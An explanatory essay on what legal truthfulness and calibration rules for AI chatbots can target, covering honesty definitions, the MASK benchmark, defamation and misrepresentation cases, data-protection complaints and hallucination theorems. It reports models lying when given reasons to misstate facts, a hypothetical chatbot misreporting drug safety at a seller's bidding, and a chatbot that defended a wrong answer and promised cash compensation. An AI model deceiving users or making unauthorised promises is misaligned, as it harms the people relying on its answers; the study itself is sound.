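# What truthfulness and calibration requirements for AI systems can legitimately target

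## What would a truthfulness or calibration rule require, and of whom?

Truthfulness and calibration requirements are rules that an AI system's statements be true and that it express as much certainty as it should. They mostly concern large language models, which generate text in reply to a user's prompt and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires models that US federal agencies buy to be "truthful" when a user seeks facts or analysis, and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". American states have turned to consumer protection law instead. Eight of them sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in October 2026, and according to the Associated Press, in *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026), they accuse the company of deceiving adults as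 well as hurting children.

Suppose a patient asks a health chatbot whether two drugs are safe together, and it answers with 90% confidence that they are. In fact, they are not. A regulator could object that the answer is false, that the chatbot is overconfident across all its answers, that the system had internally registered the danger but answered otherwise, or that the company sold an unreliable product as a reliable one. Each complaint requires different evidence. A rule's target is the feature of the system, or of its maker's conduct, that determines whether someone complied with the rule.

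### Truthful, honest and undeluded

The standard vocabulary comes from Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, a proposal for standards governing what AI systems state. They define three properties, each as an implication that must hold for every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

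Honesty links statements to beliefs, undeludedness links beliefs to the world, and a system with both is therefore truthful. The reverse does not follow. For a single answer, "these two drugs are safe together", the possibilities look like this:

| The drugs are in fact | The system believes they are | Is the answer truthful? | Is it honest? | Is the belief undeluded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dangerous | safe | no | yes | no |
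| dangerous | dangerous | no | no | yes |
| safe | dangerous | yes | no | no |
| safe | safe | yes | yes | yes |

The top row is an honest mistake, like that of a pharmacist working from an outdated handbook. The row below it is an ordinary lie. In the odd case, the system is dishonest but right. It wrongly concludes that the drugs are dangerous, calls them safe anyway because a seller's instructions favour that answer, and happens to tell the patient the truth. This breaks an honesty rule but not a truthfulness rule. Evans and colleagues consider a fully truthful system almost guaranteed to be honest, and the example suggests why, since a dishonest system would not stay this lucky over thousands of answers.

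A system that states nothing and believes nothing satisfies all three definitions. A health chatbot that replied to every question with "ask your doctor" would never break a truthfulness rule, but it would be useless. Anyone who writes such a rule therefore needs a separate reason to expect that providers will still build systems that answer questions.

Researchers disagree about what it means for a language model to "believe" something. Evans and colleagues take no firm position, but they expect a good method to ascribe beliefs that predict the system's behaviour where it acts competently and that correspond to the computations behind that behaviour. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used a working definition in *The MASK Benchmark*. They gave a model a prompt that supplied a reason to misstate a fact, for instance in a press statement, and then asked about the same fact several times in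 neutral terms. If the model answered the neutral questions consistently, they took that answer to be its belief. They counted a lie when its answer to the first prompt contradicted that belief. They scored accuracy separately, by whether the belief matched the facts.

Across 27 models, accuracy tended to rise with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores may not apply to current products, and a consistent answer in a neutral setting is only a proxy for belief. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that more knowledgeable models are automatically more honest. Ren and colleagues also depart slightly from the definition above. A system that states S with no belief either way fails the honesty implication of Evans and colleagues, but Ren and colleagues put such cases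 in a separate category and do not count them as lies.

Other writers use the words differently. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines honesty as the capacity to state both what a model believes and what is factually accurate, which combines two of the three properties. Under that definition, the honest mistake in the top row would not count as honest. A statute that required "honesty" without defining it could end up requiring only that a model state what it believes, or also that what it states be accurate.

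Calibration concerns the chatbot's stated confidence. A system is calibrated if, among the claims to which it gives probability p, a share p are true. If the chatbot is calibrated, about one in ten of its "90% sure" answers will be wrong, so its false answer about the two drugs does not by itself show that it is badly calibrated.

### The people behind the system

Law binds people and companies, not chatbots, so "the AI must be truthful" means that some person or company must ensure that the AI has a certain property. The main candidates are the provider, which develops the system and makes it available, and the deployer, which uses it in its own service. If a pharmacy chain runs its health chatbot on another company's model, the chain is the deployer.

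The executive order words its principle as a demand on the model, but the parts with legal effect bind agency heads, who may procure only models that developers built in accordance with the principle. Agencies must write the principle into their contracts, and a vendor that fails to fix a breach within a reasonable period can lose the contract and have to pay for decommissioning. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the guidance that followed from the director of the White House budget office (Vought, 2025), adds that agencies often buy through resellers and software integrators, who may know little about how the developer trained the model and have little power to change it.

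The US Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to the department's contracting officers, includes a contract clause that explains truth-seeking as an orientation toward "factual, grounded, and accurate outputs with documented limitations". The contractor warrants that it used reasonably designed processes to promote such outputs. It must also document the domains in which the system is less reliable and, once the government gives notice of repeated or systemic inaccuracy, take reasonable corrective measures at its own expense. The clause does not mention what the system believes. Under this wording, one false answer about two drugs would hardly amount to a breach, though it could be part of a record of errors that does.

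State legislation also names a person or business as the responsible party. New York's new law on chatbots and minors, in force from January 1, 2027, binds the "operator". *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (Legal 500, 2026) describes the operator as the person or business entity that provides the chatbot to a user. A pending New Jersey bill would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if the providers had taken all reasonable care (Giella, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, 2026). *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024), an academic proposal, would also place the duty on providers.

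The party that a rule can fairly bind depends partly on where the error came from. Evans and colleagues distinguish developers who build systems that do not robustly aim at truth, "principals" who instruct a system in ways that lead it to state falsehoods, and outside sources that feed it misleading information. If careless training produced the answer about the two drugs, the provider would be responsible. If the pharmacy chain had told the chatbot to play down interactions, the chain would be responsible. If the error came from a drug database that everyone had good reason to trust, Evans and colleagues would sanction nobody.

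### How a provider shapes what a system states

Providers influence their systems' answers largely through training, which happens in stages. In pretraining, the stage the Department of Energy uses to define a large language model, the developer has the model predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. After each round of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the tokens that actually came next more probable.

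Everything after that is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts and sample answers, many of them written by people for this purpose. The developer then trains the model further on these pairs until it produces similar answers.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers to the same prompt, and the developer commonly trains a second model to predict which answers people will prefer. The language model then generates new answers, and training makes those with high predicted ratings more likely.

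Reinforcement learning on checkable answers replaces human judgement with a test that a program can run, such as checking whether a calculation gives the known result or whether code works. The model makes many attempts at each task, and the algorithm makes the successful ones more likely.

### Four possible targets

A rule can apply to a single statement. If a chatbot said drugs were safe and they were not, that is enough to prove a violation. New York's law takes this approach to a narrow class of falsehoods. It makes a feature unlawful with minors if the feature causes the system to present itself as human at any point in a conversation. Evans and colleagues favour a more lenient rule against "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such.

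A rule can instead apply to many statements taken together, such as how often the chatbot errs over ten thousand questions about drug interactions, or whether its "90% sure" answers are right nine times in ten. Only a rule of this kind can target calibration. The energy department's trigger of repeated or systemic inaccuracy also applies to many statements taken together.

Besides outputs, lawmakers may also target what the maker claims and what it trains for. They could target an advertisement promising that the chatbot is as reliable as a pharmacist, or a decision to reward answers that patients like. Vought's memo allows agencies to ask vendors which pretraining and post-training steps affect the factuality of outputs, and to request benchmark scores for "honesty, or accuracy", though it defines neither word. Wachter and colleagues want to regulate design further by requiring providers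 to revise their goals so that their models draw on more plural and representative sources.

The remaining candidate is the system's internal state. The questions are whether the network had some representation of the dangerous interaction while its output called the drugs safe, and whether its internal confidence matched the 90% it stated. Researchers infer internal confidence from the system's probabilities or from the activity inside the network.

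### Three tests of legitimacy

For a rule aimed at any of these targets, the party it binds must be able to comply, an outsider must be able to verify compliance, and the state must be allowed to impose the rule.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) models an agent with two diagrams, one showing the real structure of its environment and the other showing the structure the agent believes in. Honesty depends only on the agent's own model, so the agent can always comply with a requirement to be honest. Truthfulness may be too much to require because it depends on the real structure, which the agent may not fully know. For example, if no study had yet found the drug interaction, no provider could have trained the chatbot to report it.

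Evans and colleagues offer a partial answer. A system need not know everything if it recognises what it does not know, because it can then decline to reply or state its uncertainty. The argument for honesty also has a gap when the requirement is a legal one. Honesty may be attainable for the agent but not for the company that the rule binds, because the company would have to know how to train a system to be honest.

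Truthfulness, however, is easier to verify than honesty, which is partly why Evans and colleagues prefer it. Anyone with the right pharmacological evidence can check whether two drugs are safe together without inspecting the model's internals. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda for AI safety, accepts that researchers can sometimes determine what a system assesses to be true, but calls honesty "operationally undefined" where they cannot. In procurement, Vought tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose model weights, the numbers set by training. An agency that wanted to test internal states would then probably depend on the vendor to run the test or arrange access.

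The last test is whether the state can legitimately make the demand, even if companies could meet it and inspectors could check it. Free-speech guarantees limit what a government may compel or forbid people to say, and how far they protect a model's output is a separate legal question. Someone must also decide what is true, and Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture the bodies that judge AI statements and use them for censorship or propaganda.

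The order in the Federal Register concedes part of this. It says the government should be hesitant to regulate how models function in the private marketplace, and it claims authority only as a buyer choosing what to purchase. Yet it also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that displaces truth, so the government setting the standard has already taken a side on some of the questions an evaluator would have to decide. That worry applies much less to a rule confined to drug interactions than to one covering the effect of minimum wages on employment. Evans and colleagues note that people can confidently contradict each other on the minimum wage question without either side making an obvious error.

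## Who answers when a chatbot states something false?

Defamation law already contains a narrow truthfulness rule. Someone who makes a damaging false statement about another person may have to pay compensation, or at least stop repeating it. Judges developed that law for human speakers and publishers. When a chatbot writes such a statement, a court must decide whether anyone has asserted anything and, if so, who.

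### Is a chatbot's output an assertion?

To assert something is to present it as true in a way that lets others hold someone accountable for it. Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot resembles a clerk who asserts to a customer that the bank is closed or a parrot that squawks the same words without asserting anything.

Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue in *AI Assertion* that a system must meet two requirements to make assertions. Its outputs must have the function of describing the world, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice whose members enforce its norms on each other. A model fresh from pretraining fails the first requirement, since it only continues text. Fine-tuning for correct answers may give a model's outputs a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn think such a model still cannot be sanctioned. Users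 can scold a chatbot or stop using it, but it loses nothing. If they are right, a law that held the chatbot itself to a norm of truth could not be enforced by punishing it, and liability would have to fall on a person or company.

Philip Nickel, in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013), distinguishes producing speech from answering for it. A program may compose an original message as a proxy for somebody else, to whom law or convention assigns responsibility for the message. On this view, a pharmacy chain would answer for its health chatbot's claim that two drugs are safe together, much as it answers for what a pharmacist says at the counter. But it is harder to show that the company authorized the chatbot's claim. A spokesperson usually says what the employer has approved or would approve, whereas no employee reads a chatbot's sentence before the user does. The law would therefore have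 to assign responsibility by rule, regardless of what the company wanted the chatbot to say.

One could also argue that a chatbot's output is not speech, only text that is likely to follow the prompt. Wachter and colleagues come close to this view when they call language models "incidental truth tellers", whose true answers are an accident of probability and human feedback. If nobody asserts anything, there is no statement to sue over for defamation, and an injured person would have to argue that the company supplied a defective product or performed a service carelessly. The company would also have a weaker claim to free-speech protection, because the text would express nobody's views. Providers would still bear some responsibility under this view, as the duty that Wachter and colleagues propose for them shows.

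### American courts look at the company's fault

In the United States, defamation requires fault as well as a false and damaging statement. A private plaintiff usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant, with or without ill will, knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

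The court in *Walters v. OpenAI* applied both standards to a chatbot. In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, ChatGPT answered that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its funds. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. He sued OpenAI in Georgia, where the court first let the case proceed without explaining why. On May 19, 2025, it ruled for OpenAI before trial.

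Judge Tracie Cason gave three reasons, each sufficient on its own (Tedone, 2026, *AI one year on*). First, a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have understood the output as stating actual facts about Walters. Second, Walters had not shown negligence, let alone actual malice. Third, he had no damages to claim. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that he admitted in his deposition that the output had not harmed him.

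The judge's reasoning on negligence matters most for future cases. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) quotes her reply to the argument that OpenAI was negligent because it knew ChatGPT could make mistakes. She considered this equivalent to strict liability, which applies regardless of care, because an AI developer could not operate a language model at all "without facing liability for any mistaken output the model generated". The rule she applied requires the company to take reasonable care, not to guarantee that every sentence is true. Evans and colleagues propose a similar rule against negligent falsehoods, but theirs depends on what the system could have recognised rather than on how careful its developer was.

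Judge Cason also treated Walters as a public figure, which raised the issue of actual malice, and she assessed it by what OpenAI knew. This makes actual malice very hard to prove when a chatbot produces a sentence for the first time, because nobody at the company knows the sentence exists. But once someone has told the company about a particular falsehood and the chatbot keeps repeating it, the company can no longer say it was unaware. Walters never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction, which, according to Loeb & Loeb, was another reason Georgia law barred him from punitive damages.

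Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has got further with his lawsuit against Google. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) lists the statements he attributes to Google's AI products, including that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had a criminal record, and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that these statements are true. On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case.

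The parties argued partly over "publication", the requirement that someone other than the plaintiff received the statement. Starbuck said that at least two people had approached him about falsehoods they had got from Google's AI. He also relied on the AI's own output, according to which it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck could not consistently call its AI unreliable while relying on its count of users. The objection is a good one, and the AI may well have made up the figure, but the judge could not accept the objection at this stage because she had to draw inferences in Starbuck's favour. Delaware requires only that the alleged facts be conceivable, a lower standard than the plausibility that federal courts require. The ruling is therefore only weak evidence that Google will lose.

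A Minnesota solar company, Wolf River Electric, may have the stronger claim. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results, described the company as "currently facing a lawsuit" from the state's attorney general, according to the company's complaint (Wolf River Electric, 2025). PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the government had never sued the company and that former customers blamed Google searches for their backing out. The complaint describes one customer who ended a $150,000 contract even after Wolf River's chief executive assured them the claims were false. It also alleges that none of the sources Google cited contained the information.

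The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers Wolf River's case considerably stronger than earlier ones because the company does not appear to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of real losses. If so, Wolf River would have to prove only negligence, and its case would not have the lack of damages that helped defeat Walters. In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it. The judge did not decide whether Google had been negligent.

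### German courts treat the output as the operator's own statement

German law allows a person to seek an order against a false statement without proving fault. Two courts have applied this rule to AI systems.

In August 2025 the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot, replied to a user on the social network X with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, with the remark that a high share of its money came from federal funds. Campact denied receiving any money from the state, directly or indirectly. Hamburg's regional court issued a preliminary injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG Hamburg, 2025).

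The Hamburg judges gave little weight to the fact that an AI had written the posts. They reasoned that users would still read the posts as factual claims, especially because Grok describes its own statements as based on facts. They also reasoned that xAI had made the statements its own by presenting them on an account it operated. This is close to Nickel's idea of proxy speech. The court held the company responsible because of how it had presented the words, and did not need to find that anyone at xAI had approved them or that Grok had meant anything.

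Munich's regional court went into far more detail in LG München I (2026). Two affiliated publishing companies complained about AI Overviews that appeared in January 2026 when someone searched for the name of their online shop and the German word for a scam. One overview began by affirming that the shop was known for dubious business practices. It then linked the publishers to other firms, subscription traps and frequent name changes. The leading source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

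Google relied on older rulings under which a search engine has to act only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation, because it cannot be expected to vet the whole internet. The Munich court refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews. The overview was worded and structured differently from the linked pages and contained claims that appeared in none of them. Google had introduced the system and alone controlled its algorithms. It could also compare an overview with the pages behind it, but had not done so even after the publishers complained by email and through its online form.

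The court was also concerned about a gap in protection. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never made the false claims. If Google were liable only for obviously unlawful claims, the victims of less obvious falsehoods would have no effective remedy.

Wachter and colleagues anticipated part of this reasoning in 2024. They thought the most promising route to a truth duty for AI providers was a German ruling that held Google responsible for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. The Munich court thought AI Overviews clearly went beyond autocomplete because they formulate an answer rather than just complete a question. However, its judgment is preliminary relief, and Connor reports for Deutsche Welle that Google said it would appeal.

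Liability without fault sounds like the strict liability that Judge Cason rejected, but the two courts were considering different remedies. Walters wanted to hold the company liable for a past error. The German plaintiffs wanted it to stop making particular claims, and a company can comply with such an order more easily than with a demand never to err, for instance by filtering answers about one publisher. Even then, compliance is uncertain if the system words its answers afresh each time. Google pointed out that the overviews had since changed, but the Munich court found that the old claims could return and that the publishers still needed the order. Although the order itself doesn't require fault, German courts impose fines under it only if the company is at fault for the breach.

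Where a factual claim damages someone's reputation, German law makes the speaker show that it is true. In Hamburg, xAI had the chance to respond and offered nothing about Campact's funding, so the judges treated the claim as untrue without investigating the association's accounts. In Munich, the publishers lost their challenge to the statement that they worked with a debt-collection company, because the court did not think it damaging enough to shift the burden to Google and the publishers had not disproved it. A statement can therefore count as false in these rulings because nobody showed it to be true. That is easier to verify than the truth itself, but it gives companies a reason to suppress accurate statements they cannot document.

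PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* also describes a Frankfurt case from September 2025 in which plastic surgeons lost a challenge to an overview about medical procedures. The court accepted that Google could be liable for an incorrect overview but found that this one, read in full, was not false.

### When a chatbot makes a promise

Companies have also faced claims over what a chatbot told its own user. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about flights after the death of a grandmother. The chatbot answered that a passenger could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

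The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

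Liang, a user in China, was less successful. A chatbot had also given him a wrong answer, about university admissions, and stood by it when he challenged it. According to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay*, the chatbot told him, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan," and suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan, but the court dismissed the claim. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) dates the ruling to December 29, 2025, whereas Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* places it in January 2026 and adds that neither side appealed, so it is final.

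The Hangzhou court reasoned that an AI system has no capacity for civil rights and so cannot express a legally recognised intention. The system's promise did not bind the developer either. The court applied ordinary fault-based liability to the wrong information itself. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* explains that the judges classified AI-generated content as a service rather than a product, so a user must show that the developer was at fault and that harm resulted.

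The two outcomes are compatible because the companies had given their chatbots different roles. Air Canada used its chatbot to tell customers about its services, so a customer could reasonably take an answer about fares as the airline's. The Chinese developer offered a general assistant, and nothing suggests that it had authorised the assistant to settle disputes over errors with cash. A human employee who made such an offer to a stranger would probably not bind the employer either. The comparison supports treating chatbots as proxies, but only within the role that a deployer or provider has visibly assigned to them.

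### False personal data

European data protection law covers some false statements even if they damage no one's reputation. Under the accuracy principle of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that decides how and why to process personal data must keep those data accurate and take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay.

The Austrian privacy organisation noyb brought a complaint against OpenAI on this basis in April 2024, after ChatGPT gave wrong dates of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could not block it without also blocking other information about the person. Few courts would treat a wrong birthday as defamation, but it may breach the accuracy principle.

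In March 2025 noyb complained to the Norwegian data protection authority about a more serious error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen, had asked ChatGPT about himself, and it answered that he had murdered two of his children and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it included correct details such as the number of his children and his home town. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT was searching the web for information about people and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false data might remain in the model.

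These complaints set out noyb's reading of the law, not a regulator's findings. They also expose an ambiguity about whether the principle applies to what ChatGPT tells users or to the model itself. If it applies to what ChatGPT tells users, a company can comply at least partly through web search and filters. If it applies to the model, compliance may be much harder, because a trained network has no entry for a date of birth that an engineer could look up and change. The phrase "every reasonable step" lets regulators demand what is technically feasible, but it does not settle whether a company may keep offering a system whose errors it cannot reliably correct.

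### Do disclaimers help?

OpenAI's warnings helped it defeat Walters's defamation claim. According to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025), the judge noted that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist that it can produce inaccurate information. The warnings mattered because the output defamed no one if the person reading it could not reasonably take it as a statement of fact. This reasoning depends heavily on the reader, and a journalist who has seen several warnings is in a different position from a customer who glances at a search page before hiring a solar installer.

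In Munich, Google argued more broadly that users could check the links and already knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The court answered with a doctrine from German press law about readers who see only the front page of a newspaper. If a headline makes a complete claim, a correction on an inside page does not excuse it. According to the translation in PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court described the overview as "comprehensible in and of itself", with no reference to "any unreliability of the content". The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everybody had to check every link. Air Canada made a similar argument and lost. Its chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the airline's website against another.

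If a general notice defeated every claim, providers could escape responsibility for a chatbot's statements by putting one sentence at the bottom of the screen, while still advertising the product as a source of answers. Wachter and colleagues collected examples of companies pairing such advertising with a warning. Microsoft, for instance, invited users of its Bing chatbot to "Get an actual answer" and warned elsewhere that its responses might sound convincing but be inaccurate. The Federal Trade Commission's disclosure standard addresses the separate question of whether such a warning cures misleading advertising.

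A notice also reaches only the user, whereas defamation and data protection law protect the person the statement is about. Wolf River's customer reportedly cancelled even after the chief executive told them directly that the claims were false. If so, a line saying that AI can make mistakes would hardly have saved the contract. A warning also does not make a false date of birth accurate, which is why noyb rejects disclaimers as an answer to its complaints.

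Disclaimers work best when they change how a reader understands a specific answer. A journalist who reads "I cannot open this document, so the following summary may be wrong" learns why that summary may be unreliable. A permanent footer appears under every answer, whether it names the capital of France or accuses someone of fraud, so readers learn very little from it about either. A court should give the specific warning more weight, though a provider could not rely on it if the system then stated the accusation with full confidence.

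### How far liability can go without beliefs

None of the rulings against a company depended on what a chatbot believed. LG München I interpreted statements as an unbiased and reasonable audience would understand them, and expressly set aside the speaker's subjective intention. Courts decide whether a statement is true based on evidence about the world, or on who bears the burden of producing that evidence. Responsibility depends on who operates the system and how they present its words. If a legal claim requires fault, judges can examine the company's precautions and its response to complaints.

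The Munich court even counted the absence of belief against Google. It classified the remark about dubious business practices as an opinion, which German law protects more strongly than a false statement of fact. But it gave Google's interest in free expression less weight because an algorithm had generated the opinion, which didn't express a conviction held by anyone at Google. The court also objected that the opinion rested on a false connection with other firms. A company that insists its system merely produces text may weaken its own claim to free-speech protection.

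The actual malice standard limits this approach. If a court applies it to the company, a public figure has little recourse against a chatbot's first false statement, however damaging. Looking for knowledge inside the network instead might give the public figure a remedy, but the court would need a way to establish what the system represented as true. Perjury and fraud raise the same difficulty because they also depend on what the speaker knew or believed.

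The other limit is that only people with particular kinds of grievance can bring these claims. Defamation law protects reputation, data protection law covers data about an identifiable person, and negligent misrepresentation requires that someone relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. A chatbot could misstate the interaction between two drugs ten thousand times, and probably nobody would have a case unless a patient was harmed and could trace the harm to the answer.

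## How much truth can a rule demand across all of a system's answers?

Private lawsuits leave most false answers without consequences, so lawmakers may prefer a rule that covers everything a chatbot states, even when nobody can prove a loss. No useful chatbot could comply with the simplest such rule, a ban on all false statements, because even the best evidence contains undiscovered mistakes. Systems that learn to predict text also err for a statistical reason, even about things somebody already knows.

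### Why text predictors make things up

Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a lower limit on how often certain models hallucinate. The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. One of the paper's examples is that a woman had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. The fact that 17 is smaller than 252,395 is not arbitrary, because it follows from a rule that a model can learn.

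The theorem applies to calibrated models, where "calibrated" refers to how often a model generates a piece of information, not how sure it tells the user it is. Among all the pieces of information that a calibrated model has a one-in-a-million chance of generating, the average piece makes up one millionth of the text from which the model's training data came. Pretraining pushes models towards this kind of calibration.

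The argument starts from facts missing from the training text. Some of them will appear in future text, and statisticians can estimate how many by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If many facts appear only once, many similar ones are probably missing. A calibrated model has to generate unseen claims about as often as real text does. But it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and there are vastly more false ones, since for any lunch a person actually ate, there are countless others they could have eaten. Nearly all of the unseen claims it generates will therefore be false.

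With a probability of at least 99%, the following holds for a model trained on *n* documents:

> hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

Suppose a model learns from one million documents that state one fact each, and 200,000 of these facts appear only once. Suppose also that possible falsehoods outnumber facts by a million to one and that the model is perfectly calibrated. The minimum rate of false statements is then 0.2 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 0.193, so at least 19% of the model's statements of this kind will be false, although every document it learned from was true. If the miscalibration were 0.15, the minimum would fall to about 4%.

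The proof assumes that each document contains at most one such fact, that the documents are independent samples from an unchanging world, and that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others. The last assumption matters most. If people ate the same lunch every day, a model could learn their habits and guess correctly more often.

Kalai and Vempala do not think hallucination is inevitable, despite their paper's title, "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate." Their result gives no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear many times in the training data, such as the titles of published articles. A provider could hardly use it to excuse a chatbot that gets a famous drug interaction wrong. The provider would have a better excuse if the interaction appeared in the training data only once, in a single case report.

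In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the result to models that answer prompts and can reply "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. They prove this by comparing generation with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any model can do the sorting if a statement counts as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Apart from small corrections, a model's error rate in generating text is at least twice its error rate in sorting. For a birthday that never appeared in training, sorting is little better than chance, so the model will usually generate a wrong date.

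The same inequality covers errors that have nothing to do with missing facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and each time it answered either "2" or "3". DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems step by step before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly found one. A regulator has much more reason to object to the miscount than to a wrong answer about an unknowable birthday, because another model of the same period could count the letters.

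### What abstention and retrieval change

A system that never hallucinates is easy to build. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that uses a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem doesn't apply to this program because it predicts ordinary text very poorly, but a patient doesn't need a chatbot to do that well.

If a chatbot is asked for a thousand birthdays and knows 800 of them, it will state about 199 falsehoods if it guesses the rest. If it abstains on those 200 questions, it will state none and still give the same 800 correct answers. A rule can therefore reasonably require a system not to guess when it doesn't know the answer, even though it can't require the system to know every answer.

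Current training does not reliably produce this behaviour. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers attribute such errors partly to tests that reward guessing. A regulator that counted only false answers could lead systems to decline questions they could have answered, so it should also count how often that happens.

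Another remedy is retrieval, in which the system searches a collection of documents and bases its answer on what it finds. Kalai and Vempala see a case for consulting a database of facts even if it contains nothing beyond the training data, because a model has limited capacity and may not store everything in that data.

Retrieval also makes some errors easier to prevent. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason why a model must contradict a text it has been given, since a provider can compare the answer with the text and filter out claims the text does not support. Google's overviews in the Munich case made this kind of preventable error, with claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. But if the documents are wrong, a faithful answer will be wrong too, and if they don't cover the question, the system must still decide whether to guess. Corrêa and Mönig (2024), in *Catalog of General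 Ethical Requirements for AI Certification*, would require retrieval wherever an application needs factual grounding, but would still have developers test how often the system states falsehoods.

### From false statements to negligent ones

Evans and colleagues account for these limits in their negligent-falsehood standard. They start from the aim that AI systems should avoid falsehoods, then relax it in two ways.

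The first change is that the standard applies to "suspected falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, because evaluators cannot always establish the truth. The acceptable likelihood depends on the subject and on how confident the system sounds. Suppose the evidence makes it 60% likely that two drugs are safe together. A chatbot that says it is 90% sure they are safe might violate the standard, even though the drugs are more likely safe than not.

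Evans and colleagues would penalise overconfident answers to disputed questions that evaluators cannot settle, but would allow any view stated with enough caution. A system could even suggest that the Earth is flat if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. They admit that this could lead providers to surround every sentence with caveats, but they expect irritated users to prefer systems that use fewer. However, a provider worried about penalties may not offer such a system.

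The second change is that a suspected falsehood counts as negligent only if an AI system could feasibly have recognised it. Evaluators would consider the information the system could easily access, along with anything its developer or owner should have given it. They would judge what was feasible by the abilities of contemporary AI in general, because judging by the particular system's abilities would let a company escape responsibility by releasing a weak one.

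Evaluators could judge whether a system's claim is negligent by testing comparable systems in the same situation. Evans and colleagues imagine a sales system that claims its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type, UVB. If almost all other sales systems would describe the hats more accurately or admit that they don't know, the claim is negligent. This comparison fails if every seller has the same incentive to let its system exaggerate. Evaluators might then have to build their own system for comparison.

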